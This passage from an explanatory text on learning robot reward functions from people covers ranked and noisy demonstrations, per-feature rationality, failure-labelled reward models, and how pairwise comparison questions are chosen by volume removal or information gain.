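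Kwon and colleagues modelled these choices with cumulative prospect theory, a behavioural economics model in which people perceive rewards and probabilities in a distorted way. The model raises each gain to a power of 1 or less. With a power of 0.8, for instance, 20 points feel like 11.0 and 105 points feel like 41.4. A one-in-five chance of 41.4 is worth 8.3, which is less than the 11.0 for the stable tower. The model also distorts the probabilities and can give losses more weight than gains.

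This model fitted the choices much better than the Boltzmann model. But it has five extra parameters, and in the tower study the researchers scored both models on the choices they used to fit them. The lab experiment is better evidence that the model is useful. When the robot used this model to predict which cup the person would take, it got in the way less, and the ten participants finished their towers sooner.

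The cautious choice may be correct. If people also hate watching a tower collapse, a robot would be wrong to build the unstable tower for them.

### Ranking clumsy demonstrations

People who cannot perform a task well may still know which of their attempts were better. T-REX, a method that Brown and colleagues published in 2019, trains a reward function to give higher-ranked demonstrations higher scores. The robot then searches for the behaviour that scores highest, which may be better than anything the person showed.

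Suppose a person guides a robot arm past a box three times and ranks the attempts from worst to best. The attempts score (0.3, 0.4), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.7) on progress and clearance. Positive weights on both features would explain this ranking. Any such weights would score a detour at (0.8, 0.8) higher than all three attempts, so the robot would choose it even though the person never managed it.

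T-REX needs a ranking, so somebody usually has to judge the demonstrations. D-REX, from the same year, generates the ranking automatically. It trains a policy to imitate the demonstrations, adds increasing amounts of random noise to the policy's actions, and assumes that noisier runs are worse. In 2020, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay refined the idea with self-supervised reward regression, which fits a curve to how performance falls as the noise increases.

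Noise is a reasonable guide when the imitated policy is already fairly good, but it can mislead when the person always errs in the same direction. For example, a person who wants to reach the goal but always plays safe might demonstrate a movement with progress of 0.2 and clearance of 1.0. If their true weights are 0.8 for progress and 0.6 for clearance, this movement scores 0.76. Noise might push the arm closer to the goal, with progress of 0.4 and clearance of 0.9, which scores 0.86. An automatic ranking would count the better movement as worse, and the robot would learn to value the person's excessive caution.

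Extrapolation can also go too far. In Basu and colleagues' study, three students were driven in their own style without knowing it and remarked that the car left more room than they would have. A robot trained only on rankings that favor the larger gap has no evidence of where extra space stops being better.

Later work on reward models that score robot videos gives another reason to be cautious about artificial mistakes. In *Position*, a paper arguing that robots need more data on bad behaviour, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) tested one such model, ReWind. It learns what failure looks like from shuffled or altered recordings of successes. They argue that these recordings do not resemble the failures that occur when a robot acts and reacts in the real world. The criticism applies less directly to D-REX, whose noisy runs come from a policy in action, but random noise need not produce the mistakes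 that people or trained robots make either.

### Estimating each demonstrator's skill

When several people teach the same robot, it can try to estimate how skilled each one is. Beliaev and Pedarsani proposed an IRL method in 2025 that estimates the demonstrators' expertise along with the reward. In its simplest form, this means giving each teacher a rationality coefficient, with lower values for clumsier teachers so that their demonstrations count for less.

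A consistent mistake can look like skill. Suppose two people want the same balance of progress and clearance, and the robot is deciding between the balanced and cautious weights from the earlier example. One person demonstrates the detour (B) three times. The other plays it safe and demonstrates the movement that stops far short of the goal (C) three times.

| What the robot assumes about the two people | Belief in balanced weights |
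|---|---|
| Both are skilled (β = 5) | 3% |
| The first is skilled (β = 5) and the second is clumsy (β = 1) | 59% |
| Each is equally likely to be skilled or clumsy | 20% |

The robot's estimate shifts towards the right weights if it is told who is clumsy, but towards the wrong ones if it has to estimate skill from the demonstrations, because three identical safe movements look like the work of a skilled person who wants caution. To correct this, the robot needs separate evidence of skill, such as how accurately each person can guide the arm along a path it shows them. More demonstrations from the same two people would not solve the problem.

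Pooling demonstrations from different people also assumes that they want the same thing. If one driver likes a large gap and another a small one, a robot that learns a single reward function may treat the difference in taste as a difference in skill.

### Asking about neglected features

A person can be careful about one part of a task and careless about another, so Merker and colleagues give each feature its own rationality coefficient:

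P(person demonstrates ξ) ∝ exp(β₁w₁Φ₁(ξ) + β₂w₂Φ₂(ξ) + …)

Here Φ₁ might be distance to the laptop, w₁ how much the person cares about it, and β₁ how reliably they attend to it while demonstrating. As with a single coefficient, only the product of β₁ and w₁ affects the prediction, but with separate coefficients the ambiguity affects the relative sizes of the weights as well as their overall scale. If β₁ is 0, the demonstrations contain no information about w₁. Separate coefficients help only if the robot has other information about which features the person attended to.

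Merker and colleagues use how much each feature varies across demonstrations to infer which features a person was attending to. If someone keeps the cup almost perfectly upright every time but passes the laptop at 20, 50 and 80 centimetres, they were probably attending to the cup and not to the laptop. Tilt and distance have different scales, so their raw variances are hard to compare. The researchers therefore simulate demonstrators who pursue some features and ignore others, and record how much each feature typically varies when it is pursued and when it is ignored.

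The robot then checks every possible set of neglected features and selects the one that best explains the variances. Four features give 16 sets and eight give 256, so a language model first removes features that people are unlikely to care about in the task.

Next, the robot names the feature it is unsure how to handle, such as the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations that focus on it. It fits one set of reward weights to all the demonstrations but uses different coefficients for the old and new ones. The laptop distance gets a low coefficient in the original demonstrations and a high one in the new ones, while the other features get the reverse.

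The researchers first tested this in simulation, with a seven-jointed arm that carried coffee past a laptop and a person. Each run began with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features, then added up to five that targeted the features the robot had identified. The method generally learned better rewards than asking about random features did, and it came close to a version told which features the demonstrator had neglected.

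One exception was height above the table, where the learned reward was already good at the start. Trajectories that did well on the other three features also happened to do well on height, so neglecting a feature does not always cause harm. The simulated demonstrators followed the same formula that the robot assumed, which made the test easier than learning from real people would be.

In the user study, 12 people guided a real Franka arm by hand as it carried a mug. The researchers told them to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from electronics and people. Each participant taught the robot in three conditions: unguided, where it only asked for a demonstration; rollout, where it first performed the movement it currently ranked best; and explanation, where it named the feature it was uncertain about. Participants gave three demonstrations for each of two neglected features,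 distance to a person and distance to the laptop.

The researchers combined these with a fixed set of initial demonstrations and measured how much the learned reward improved. They scored it by the true reward of the trajectories it ranked highest, as a fraction of the range from worst to best. They also used the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire on how demanding a task felt.

| Condition | Change in reward score | Workload (NASA-TLX) | Time per demonstration | Participants who preferred it |
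|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | −0.018 | 28.1 | 17.3 s | 2 |
| Rollout | −0.016 | 28.3 | 14.6 s | 5 |
| Explanation | +0.021 | 25.6 | 16.6 s | 5 |

Only the explanation condition improved the reward, and its advantage over each of the other conditions was statistically significant (p < 0.001). Differences in workload, time and preference were not statistically significant. People who liked the rollout said it gave them a concrete movement to correct, while those who liked the explanation said it showed them where to focus their effort.

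However, the gain of 0.021 came from combining the explanation with the separate coefficients. When the researchers used the same demonstrations without the separate coefficients, the score fell by 0.017, about as much as in the other two conditions. When they applied the coefficients in all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly. The study therefore does not clearly show that explanations led people to give better demonstrations. Explanations may help mainly by letting the robot weight each demonstration according to what the person was trying to show.

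The demonstrations also suggest that naming a feature directed participants' attention to it but did not make clear what kind of demonstration the robot needed. On average, participants kept almost the same distance from the named object in all three conditions. The explanation mainly made them differ more from each other. Some moved as far from the laptop as possible, while others came closer to show a safe working distance.

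The study also left out the detection step, because the robot always named the right feature. With real demonstrations, that step could fail in at least two ways. If the laptop is at the far edge of the table in every scene, its distance from the arm may hardly vary, and the robot could wrongly infer that the demonstrator was being careful about that distance. A driver who consistently follows too closely would also show little variation in following distance, so the method would not flag the gap Basu and colleagues found between how people drive and how they want to be driven. Merker and colleagues suggest that future versions could also ask people for comparative judgments.

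### Learning from behaviour labelled as bad

A poor demonstration misleads the robot because the robot treats it as a good one. In the earlier two-feature example, one clumsy demonstration of C lowers the robot's belief in balanced weights, which are the correct ones, from 50% to 16%. If the person instead tells the robot that C went wrong and that B was better, the belief rises to 68% at the same β of 5.

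*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) notes that the main collections of teleoperated robot data consist mostly of successes, so they have few examples near the boundary between acceptable, mediocre and failed behaviour. Researchers often filter out failures because they collect the data for imitation learning, where a robot would copy the mistakes.

Tian and colleagues argue that this makes reward models give scores that are too high. They tested three models that take a video of a robot and the task instruction as input and assign a score at each moment. Human evaluators had already rated the same runs in RoboArena, a project that tests robots at several sites. On picking and placing, the models ranked two runs in the same order as the evaluators 72 to 77% of the time. On tool use, they did so only 52 to 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a separate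 test, a robot knocked a lid into a bowl despite an instruction not to, and all three models still gave the run high scores.

The researchers then gave one of the three reward models, GVL, examples of failure before it scored new runs. GVL prompts a general-purpose vision-language model, GPT-5 in these tests, to analyse and score a video. Written descriptions of failures made little difference. Adding videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and pushing. Pouring and tool use also required moment-by-moment scores, which raised accuracy by about 10%.

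These results support the claim that labelled failures help, but some of the gain may come from seeing any scored example of the task. The experiment compared different ways of presenting bad examples and had no condition with an equal number of labelled good ones. The researchers also tested the remedy on only one of the three models, adding the examples to its prompt rather than its training data.

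Internet footage of accidents and failures rarely shows robots and does not come with human judgments of what a robot did wrong. Tian and colleagues give this reply to the objection that vision-language models have already seen plenty of such footage. Another objection they consider is that the models lack information they need because cameras miss forces and touch. But the human evaluators could judge the runs without feeling those forces, which suggests that missing information is not the whole explanation.

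A third objection is that collecting failures is costly and sometimes dangerous, and that a reward model could instead learn to recognise when it is uncertain. Tian and colleagues answer that a model trained only on successes has little basis for estimating how often it wrongly approves a failure. They mainly ask laboratories to keep the failures that already happen in routine work. Simulators can supply more, but *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* warns that these failures reflect the simulator's physics and its designers' categories of failure.

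Other recent projects have put failures into the training data. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on a million trajectories, including failed ones, from 21 types of robot. They report that its rewards generalise better than those of earlier methods.

*Better Reward Models for Robots* describes RoboReward, a reward model whose developers added validated failures to successful demonstrations. A robot trained with its rewards placed a toy on a towel in 50% of attempts, compared with 10% using rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model, and 75% using rewards a person assigned by hand. The two reward models differ in more than their use of failures, so the comparison cannot show how much the failures contributed.

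Labelled failures are most useful when the label reflects what the person wants. Almost anyone can label a dropped cup as a failure, but only the passenger can judge whether a car follows a little too closely. Basu and colleagues obtained that judgment by having people experience several driving styles and rate them. Tian and colleagues also relied on human choices. They had GVL score two runs moment by moment, several times, and kept a set of scores that ranked the runs in the same order as a person had.

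## How much one comparison can tell the robot

A person can compare two movements without performing either, so an awkward controller doesn't affect the answer. Palan and colleagues objected that comparisons are an inefficient way to learn a continuous function. Each answer does carry little information, but continuity isn't the obstacle, because enough yes-or-no answers can determine a number to any precision. The robot needs many comparisons when there are many features, when people answer wrongly, or when it asks questions whose answers add little information.

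### Each answer cuts the possible weights in two

With only two options, the Boltzmann formula simplifies to

P(person picks ξ₁ over ξ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · w · (Φ(ξ₁) − Φ(ξ₂))))

Under the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, the probability that a person prefers one trajectory to another depends only on how the two differ. If both pass a laptop at the same distance, the robot learns nothing from the answer about how much that distance matters to the person.

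We can picture each set of weights as an arrow from a central point, where only the direction matters. Each question corresponds to a flat boundary through the centre (a line for two features, a plane for three) that separates the arrows favouring the first trajectory from those favouring the second. If the person never errs, their answer rules out every arrow on the side favouring the trajectory they rejected. If they sometimes err, the answer only makes those arrows less likely, and it gives the least information about arrows near the boundary, because people with those weights would be almost indifferent.

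In the earlier example with two features, the direct path A and the detour B earn equal reward when progress counts three times as much as clearance. If someone picks B, the robot can rule out every reward function that gives progress more relative weight than that.

A series of well-placed boundaries works like a binary search. Suppose both weights are positive, so that the direction is an angle between 0° (only progress matters) and 90° (only clearance matters). The balanced person's weights of 0.8 and 0.6 give an angle of about 37°. The robot shows pairs in which one trajectory has 1.0 more clearance and the other has more progress.

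| Progress given up for 1.0 more clearance | Balanced person picks | Range left |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | More progress | 0° to 45° |
| 0.41 | More clearance | 22.5° to 45° |
| 0.67 | More clearance | 33.8° to 45° |
| 0.82 | More progress | 33.8° to 39.4° |

Four error-free answers narrow the range to less than 6°, and ten would narrow it to less than 0.1°. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) compares this kind of search to an eye test, where an optician finds one prescription among millions by asking "better or worse?" a few times.

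### Counting the answers a robot needs

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. One comparison therefore carries at most one bit, and less if the robot could partly predict the answer or the person might be wrong.

This limit gives a rough minimum for the number of questions. A series of n answers can come out in 2ⁿ different ways, so the robot can reach at most 2ⁿ different conclusions. Suppose it has to find the direction of the weights to within a small angle e, in radians. With d features, a direction has d − 1 degrees of freedom, because the length doesn't matter, so there are roughly (1/e)^(d−1) directions to tell apart. The robot then needs about

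n = (d − 1) · log₂(1/e)

answers. An angle of 0.1 radians, or about 6°, corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.995. To get that close, the robot needs about 10 answers with 4 features and 63 with 20.

These are order-of-magnitude figures. Using the exact share of directions within 0.1 radians of a given one raises them to 12 and 67. They are also minimums, which the robot can approach only if every question splits the remaining possibilities evenly and the person never makes a mistake.

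Under the formula, increasing precision takes fewer extra answers than adding features. Halving the angle takes only 3 more answers with 4 features, or 19 more with 20. *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons* (Canal, Massimino and colleagues, 2019) proves a similar result for any way of choosing questions. Its lower limit on the typical error halves with every d additional answers. The paper uses an ideal-point model, in which items and the person's ideal are points in a space and the person prefers whichever item is closer to the ideal. This model differs from a linear reward, but each answer still cuts the space with a flat boundary.

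### What wrong answers cost

If a person is right 80% of the time, each answer gives the robot at most 0.28 bits of information. This is the full bit minus the 0.72 bits of uncertainty that remain in an 80:20 chance. Dividing the earlier minimums by 0.28 gives a rough estimate of how many answers the robot needs.

| Answers that are right | Most information per answer | Answers needed, 4 features | Answers needed, 20 features |
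|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 bit | 10 | 63 |
| 90% | 0.53 bits | 19 | 119 |
| 80% | 0.28 bits | 36 | 227 |
| 70% | 0.12 bits | 84 | 530 |
| 60% | 0.03 bits | 340 | 2,200 |

With the three features of Palan and colleagues' Fetch task, the estimate is 7 answers if all are correct, or 24 if 80% are correct. Palan and colleagues gave their simulated learner 25 answers.

Accuracy is constant in the table, but under the Bradley-Terry model it falls as the robot closes in on the person's weights. The later trades in the binary search above are hard to judge because they are nearly balanced for this person. At β = 5, the probabilities of the four answers in the table are 73%, 79%, 58% and 57%, so the person gets all four right only 19% of the time. A robot that threw away half the range after each answer would usually discard the true value. The robot therefore has to keep a belief over the whole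 range and ask several questions around the same boundary.

Later gains in precision therefore take more questions than the counting formula suggests. For one of their strategies, Canal and colleagues prove an upper limit on the expected number of questions. One part of the limit matches the minimum for perfect answers, and the other comes from noise. The noise part roughly quadruples when the robot tries to halve its typical error, grows with the square of the number of dimensions, and vanishes as answers become perfectly reliable. Canal and colleagues suspect that noise forces every strategy to ask extra questions like these, but they could not prove it.

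The guarantee concerns the volume of the robot's belief, which is not quite the same as its error. A long, needle-shaped belief has a small volume, but the robot's estimate may still be far off along its length. The estimate would then be accurate for most combinations of weights and inaccurate for one.

### Badly chosen questions

A question is useful only if its boundary passes through the region where the person's weights might still be. As that region shrinks, random questions mostly miss it. A randomly oriented boundary has about a 3% chance of separating two sets of weights 0.1 radians apart, however many features there are.

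In the two-feature example, four well-chosen questions narrowed a 90° range to 5.6°. If the boundaries instead fell at random angles across the 90°, the robot would need about 30 questions on average to narrow the range that far. To reach 0.7°, it would need 7 well-chosen questions or about 250 random ones.

Jamieson and Nowak found a much larger gap for the stricter goal of recovering a person's exact ranking of a set of objects, such as a library of robot trajectories. The objects are points in d-dimensional space, and the person ranks them by distance from an ideal point. Linear rewards are a special case of this model.

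One hundred objects form 4,950 pairs. If any ranking were possible, finding the right one would take at least 525 comparisons. If the objects lie in two dimensions, only about 12 million rankings are possible, so the minimum falls to 24. But someone who picks pairs at random needs to compare at least 3,500 of the 4,950 for an even chance of finding the ranking.

Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm avoids this waste by skipping every question whose answer follows from earlier ones. They prove that, averaged over the possible rankings of n objects in d dimensions, it needs at most a constant multiple of d · log n questions. In simulations with 100 objects, between 1 and 100 dimensions and error-free answers, it never used more than twice the minimum number of questions. They note that the problem closely resembles learning a half-space, the standard machine learning problem of finding a flat boundary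 between two classes of examples.

A robot doesn't usually need the exact ranking, only weights close enough to produce good behaviour, so random questions are less inefficient than the figure of 3,500 suggests. But perfect bisection isn't always possible. Jamieson and Nowak show that even in two dimensions, some arrangements of 100 objects could require 99 questions. A robot is also limited to showing movements that its body and the scene allow. Finding the best adaptive series of questions is also NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently for large problems. Bıyık and colleagues, who cite Ailon (2012) for this result, therefore have the robot choose one question at a time.

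Canal and colleagues tested active questioning with noisy answers. They placed simulated users at random on a map of 10,000 foods, built from people's judgments of similarity, and asked each user 80 questions. In a four-dimensional version of the map, their active strategies located the users' preferences more accurately than random questions did, even when the users' errors followed a different formula from the one the algorithm assumed.

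Random questions also beat two older active methods, one adapted from Jamieson and Nowak's. Neither took noise into account when choosing questions. Both also estimated the user's position more crudely, so the result doesn't show that their questions were worse than random ones. But it does suggest that choosing questions actively doesn't make up for a poor model of people's mistakes.

Random questions can also fail because the trajectories rarely differ in the feature that matters most. In one of Larian and colleagues' simulations, an agent had to reach a goal without touching lava, which carried by far the largest penalty. Few randomly drawn pairs differed in how much lava they touched, and the learner gained little from many of the comparisons. With random feedback, it learned better from emergency stops than from comparisons. In an emergency stop, a simulated teacher halted the agent,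 usually just before it entered the lava.

### How much a demonstration can carry

A demonstration can carry more information than a comparison. If the person can choose reliably among N distinguishable trajectories, a demonstration can carry up to log₂ N bits. With 1,024 trajectories, that is 10 bits, the most that ten comparisons can carry.

Only distinguishable movements count towards the limit, meaning those that the person can reliably produce and that would suit people with different weights. The arm in the earlier example had 3⁷⁰ possible action sequences, which would put the limit at 111 bits if they all counted. But nobody can steer an arm precisely enough to select one of those sequences, and many of them have almost the same features.

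Bıyık and colleagues argue that a comparison is much less informative than a demonstration because it carries at most one bit. However, a demonstration's higher limit doesn't guarantee that it carries more information in practice, as the three trajectories from the earlier example show. A goes straight to the goal, B takes the detour, and C stays well away from the box. The robot assigns equal probability to the balanced and cautious weights, and β is 5 for both kinds of teaching.

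| What the person does | Expected information gain |
|---|---|
| Chooses between A and B | 0.06 bits |
| Chooses between B and C | 0.17 bits |
| Chooses between A and C | 0.37 bits |
| Demonstrates A, B or C | 0.22 bits |

The best comparison carries more information than the demonstration, and six times as much as the worst comparison. People with either set of weights would often demonstrate B, so the robot often can't infer from a demonstration which set a person has. The choice between A and C leaves out B, the shared favourite. If the person were also clumsier when demonstrating, with a β of 1, the demonstration would carry only 0.02 bits.

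This small example favours comparisons because the robot has only two candidates to separate, so no kind of teaching could give it more than one bit of information. With many features and many possible trajectories, a good demonstration can narrow the range of several weights at once.

Larian and colleagues measured the advantage of demonstrations over comparisons in a small grid world with two features. They drew between 1 and 20 pieces of error-free feedback at random and calculated what share of the possible weights remained, repeating this 100 times for each amount and type of feedback. A single demonstration left only a narrow wedge of weights, because it showed that the chosen action was at least as good as the alternatives at every step. A single comparison left a wide wedge, and comparisons came close to demonstrations only after about 15 answers.

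Larian and colleagues found that demonstrations left a smaller wedge of possible reward directions than comparisons at every budget they tried. The gap narrowed as the budget grew, but comparisons never overtook demonstrations, although the paper's discussion describes them as doing so. The comparisons were also chosen at random, which is a weak way to use them. If the grid world offers suitable pairs of paths, 10 well-chosen comparisons could cut the wedge to about a thousandth of all directions.

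### What unlimited comparisons could reveal

The order reverses with unlimited feedback, where Larian and colleagues prove that a complete set of comparisons leaves less doubt about the reward than a complete set of demonstrations. A perfect demonstration shows that one trajectory is at least as good as every other one from the same starting point. Comparisons can establish the same facts and also show how the person ranks two trajectories that are both worse than the best.

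If the balanced person only demonstrates trajectory B, every direction between 18° and 72° remains possible, on the scale from 0° to 90°. If the robot also asks the person to compare A and C, the person picks A, which means that progress has the larger weight. This halves the range, to between 18° and 45°. The robot also learns from this answer to reach past the box when it is right next to the goal, which it could not learn from the demonstrations of B.

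The proposition assumes that the reward is linear in known features, that the answers are free of errors, and that the comparisons cover every pair of trajectories, including pairs that start in different places. For 1,024 trajectories, that would be more than 500,000 pairs, although many answers would follow from others.

Larian and colleagues also assume that at least one comparison gives the robot information that the demonstrations don't already imply. This rules out environments in which the two methods would leave the robot with the same doubt. The proof therefore shows that comparisons never leave more doubt than perfect demonstrations, but the claim that they leave less depends on this assumption.

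The proposition also assumes that the demonstrator never errs. If the balanced person's mistakes followed the Boltzmann model, a robot that watched long enough would learn without asking that this person prefers A to C, in line with Skalse and Abate's result for noisy demonstrators.

Larian and colleagues' two findings are compatible because the experiment measures how much doubt remains after a few pieces of feedback, while the proposition concerns the doubt that would remain after all possible feedback. A guarantee about every possible pair doesn't help someone who plans to answer 15 questions.

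### Why people give wrong answers

People sometimes answer wrongly because the two options are too similar to judge. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a car learning how fast to merge, with any speed between 20 and 30 mph equally likely. A correct answer to whether the person prefers 24.9 or 25.1 mph would halve the range, but a passenger could hardly feel the difference, so the answer would be close to random. Participants in the team's user studies said they couldn't tell some pairs apart.

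A robot can let people answer that two trajectories are "about equal." In the model Bıyık and colleagues use, the chance of that answer depends on the smallest difference a person can notice. Suppose β is 1 and the trajectories' rewards differ by 1. A person who has to choose picks the worse trajectory 27% of the time. With the "about equal" option and the researchers' setting for the smallest noticeable difference, the person picks the worse trajectory 12% of the time and answers "about equal" 38% of the time. The option consistently reduced the number of wrong answers in their simulations.

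Pairs can also be too different. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) argues that people lose their basis for comparison when two options have little in common. The usual model with a fixed β instead assumes that people become more reliable as the difference in reward grows.

Nadagouda and colleagues use an ideal-point model in which a person judges less precisely the further the options are from their ideal. For example, a driver whose ideal following distance is 30 metres may find it hard to choose between 60 metres and 100, because both are far from the ideal even though 60 is much closer. Reliability never rises above a fixed ceiling, however large the difference between the options, and the most useful pairs are moderately far apart. This effect is an assumption about people, so its fit to a particular robot task needs to be tested.

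Inattention causes a different problem, because someone who looks away can get even an easy question wrong. The Bradley-Terry model treats such an error as nearly impossible when β is high, so one mistake can outweigh several correct answers. Suppose a balanced person accidentally picks C over B. If the robot assumes β is 5, the mistake shifts the odds towards cautious weights by a factor of about 4, and about two correct answers to the same question cancel it. If the robot assumes β is 20, the factor is about 1,100, and cancelling the mistake takes about four correct answers.

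The robot can limit the effect of a mistaken answer by assuming that the person sometimes answers at random. If it assumes a 5% chance of a random answer, the same slip at β = 20 shifts the odds by a factor of only about 30. The robot then learns a little less when the person is paying attention, because it treats every answer as possibly random.

Repeating a question helps only if the mistakes are independent. If each answer has an 80% chance of being right, a majority vote is then right 90% of the time with three answers and 94% with five. But Jamieson and Nowak point out that a single person may give the same wrong answer every time. Someone who misjudges how close the arm passes to the box, for instance, will probably misjudge it again.

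Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm handles such persistent errors by comparing both objects with several others, rather than repeating the question, and taking a vote on which of the two the answers imply the person prefers. They tested it on people's judgments of how similar 100 sounds were. When the sounds were placed in two dimensions, the algorithm needed only 14.5% of the possible comparisons, but its rankings disagreed with 31% of the human judgments. Even a map based on all the similarity data disagreed with 23%. Some of this disagreement may come from human error, and some from fitting the judgments into two dimensions.

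All of these problems make it hard to set β. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* reports that setting β too high is dangerous, and the slip at β = 20 shows how this danger can arise with comparisons. A robot could try to estimate β by repeating some questions and counting how often the person's answer changes. But a person who makes the same mistake every time would look perfectly reliable, so the robot would set β too high.

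## How the robot chooses which trajectories to compare

Random questions often give a robot little information, so researchers have it choose each pair of trajectories based on its current belief about the reward function. One popular rule, volume removal, gives its highest score to a pair of identical trajectories. Information gain avoids this flaw by also estimating how sure the person will be of their answer. More recent methods mostly keep the idea of information gain but change where the pairs come from, the scene they take place in, or what the person can infer from watching them.

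### Sample, score, ask, update

The robot repeats four steps. It first draws a sample of possible reward weights from its belief. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) drew 100 sets of weights using a random walk similar to PolicyWalk's.

The robot then scores candidate pairs. For each pair and each sampled set of weights, the Boltzmann formula gives the probability that a person with those weights would pick the first trajectory. The scoring rule turns each pair's 100 probabilities into a single score. The robot shows the person the pair with the highest score, uses the answer to update its belief, and draws a new sample.

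### Volume removal

Sadigh and colleagues introduced volume removal to robotics in 2017. When the robot updates its belief about the reward function after an answer, the probabilities add up to less than 1 until it rescales them. The shortfall is the volume that the answer removed, and the robot picks the pair of trajectories with the largest expected shortfall.

Let p be the average probability, over the sampled weights, that the person picks the first trajectory. If they do, the total falls from 1 to p, which removes 1 − p. If they pick the second, it falls to 1 − p, which removes p. The expected volume removed is therefore

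p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

The score is largest when p is one half, where it equals 0.5, so the rule favours questions whose answers the robot can't predict. But two identical trajectories also get this maximum score, because everyone picks the first with probability one half, whatever their weights. The robot learns nothing from the answer, which halves the probability of every set of weights, so that rescaling restores the belief it started with.

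Bıyık and colleagues proved in 2019 that the pair of trajectories with the highest volume removal score is useless. They also explained that volume removal had still worked in practice because the score has many local peaks, and a search algorithm usually stops at one of them before it finds that pair.

### Information gain

Under information gain, the robot chooses the question that should reduce its uncertainty about the weights the most. Bıyık and colleagues show that this equals the difference between two uncertainties about the answer:

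information gain = H(p) − average of H(p_w) over the sampled weights

Here p_w is the probability that a person with weights w picks the first trajectory, and p is again the average of these probabilities. H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of the answer in bits, which is 1 when both answers are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the person's weights, so it measures how close the person is to guessing.

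Bıyık and colleagues illustrate the difference with two extreme questions. In the first, both trajectories are equally good for every possible person, so everyone guesses. In the second, one trajectory is clearly better under half of the possible weights, and the other is clearly better under the rest.

| | Everyone guesses | Everyone is sure |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance of picking the first trajectory | 50% | 50% |
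| Volume removal score | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Robot's uncertainty | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Person's uncertainty | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Information gain | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Volume removal scores the two questions equally because it uses only the average chance of each answer, which is the same for both questions. Information gain gives the first question its lowest possible score and the second its highest.

The same kind of near-tie occurs in the earlier example with trajectories A (straight to the goal), B (the detour) and C (well away from the box). In that example, balanced and cautious weights are equally likely and β is 5.

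| Pair | Volume removal score | Robot's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 0.500 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| B and C | 0.465 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| A and C | 0.464 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| A and B | 0.275 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.06 |

Volume removal ranks the pair of identical trajectories first and scores the next two pairs almost equally, although the robot would learn more than twice as much from comparing A with C as from comparing B with C. A cautious person almost always prefers C to A but is nearly indifferent between B and C, choosing B 41% of the time.

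If people never made mistakes, the second term would be zero for any pair that isn't exactly tied, and both rules would rank those pairs in the same order. The advantage of information gain therefore depends on how well the robot's model predicts people's mistakes, as Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge. If the robot sets β too high, it will treat a hard question as an easy one.

### Testing the two rules

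Bıyık and colleagues first compared the rules on simulated people with 100 randomly chosen sets of true weights. They used four tasks: an abstract control problem, a driving simulator (Driver), a robot that tosses an object into baskets (Tosser) and a simulated Fetch arm. In all four, the alignment score rose faster when the robot chose its questions by information gain. The simulated people also answered fewer of these questions wrongly, especially early on.

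Much of the difference in wrong answers arose because volume removal tended to choose hard questions. Information gain produced only slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions. Random pairs are often easy to judge, but the robot can often predict the answer and so learns little from it.

The researchers then tested the rules on people, 15 for Driver and Tosser and 12 for a real Fetch arm. Participants first ranked the features by importance, to encourage consistent answers. For each task, they then answered 30 questions in random order, 15 chosen by each rule, without knowing which rule had chosen which question. After each question, they rated how easy the choice was and said whether they could tell the two trajectories apart.

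Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier than the volume-removal questions in all three tasks (p < 0.005). Volume removal produced several pairs of trajectories per person that participants couldn't tell apart. Information gain produced significantly fewer such pairs in Driver (p < 0.05) and Tosser (p < 0.005), but the researchers do not report a significant difference for the Fetch arm.

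At the end of the Driver and Tosser tasks, participants watched two trajectories, each optimised for the weights learned with one of the two rules. They rated their agreement with the statement that trajectory A, from information gain, matched their preferences better than trajectory B. On average they agreed in both tasks (p < 0.05). The wording may have raised their ratings, since some people tend to agree with any statement they are given. The researchers skipped this step for the Fetch arm because optimising its trajectories would have taken too much computation.

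The study gives good evidence that information gain produces easier questions than volume removal. It didn't test random questions or demonstrations, so it doesn't show how easy information gain is for people compared with either.

### Letting people answer "about equal"

Letting people answer "about equal" also changes how the robot scores questions. With three possible answers, volume removal is largest when each has a one-in-three chance, which gives a score of 0.67. With the researchers' setting for the smallest noticeable difference, a person shown two identical trajectories says "about equal" 46% of the time and picks each trajectory 27% of the time. That pair scores 0.64, which is close to the maximum, but it is no longer the best possible question. In the simulations, the option helped volume removal considerably, but the robot still learned faster with information gain.

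An "about equal" answer also gives the robot information. B and C earn the same reward when clearance counts three times as much as progress, so someone who can't choose between them probably has weights near that ratio. A forced choice reveals only which side of the ratio they are on. When Bıyık and colleagues ran simulations in which the robot ignored every "about equal" answer, it learned more slowly in Driver, Tosser and Fetch, but almost as fast in the abstract control problem.

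People differ in how small a difference they can notice, and the robot doesn't know each person's threshold in advance. In another set of simulations, each simulated person had a different threshold, which the robot had to estimate along with the weights. It learned more slowly than a robot that knew the threshold, but faster than one that forced people to choose. The user study did not include the option, so these results come only from simulated people.

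### When to stop asking

Each question takes up the person's time, and later answers tend to give the robot less information. Bıyık and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from each question's information gain. The robot asks the question with the highest net value, or stops if that value is negative.

The cost can depend on the question. In one version, it is lower when the two trajectories differ much more in one feature than in any other, because people may find such pairs easier to interpret:

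cost = ε − largest feature difference + second-largest feature difference

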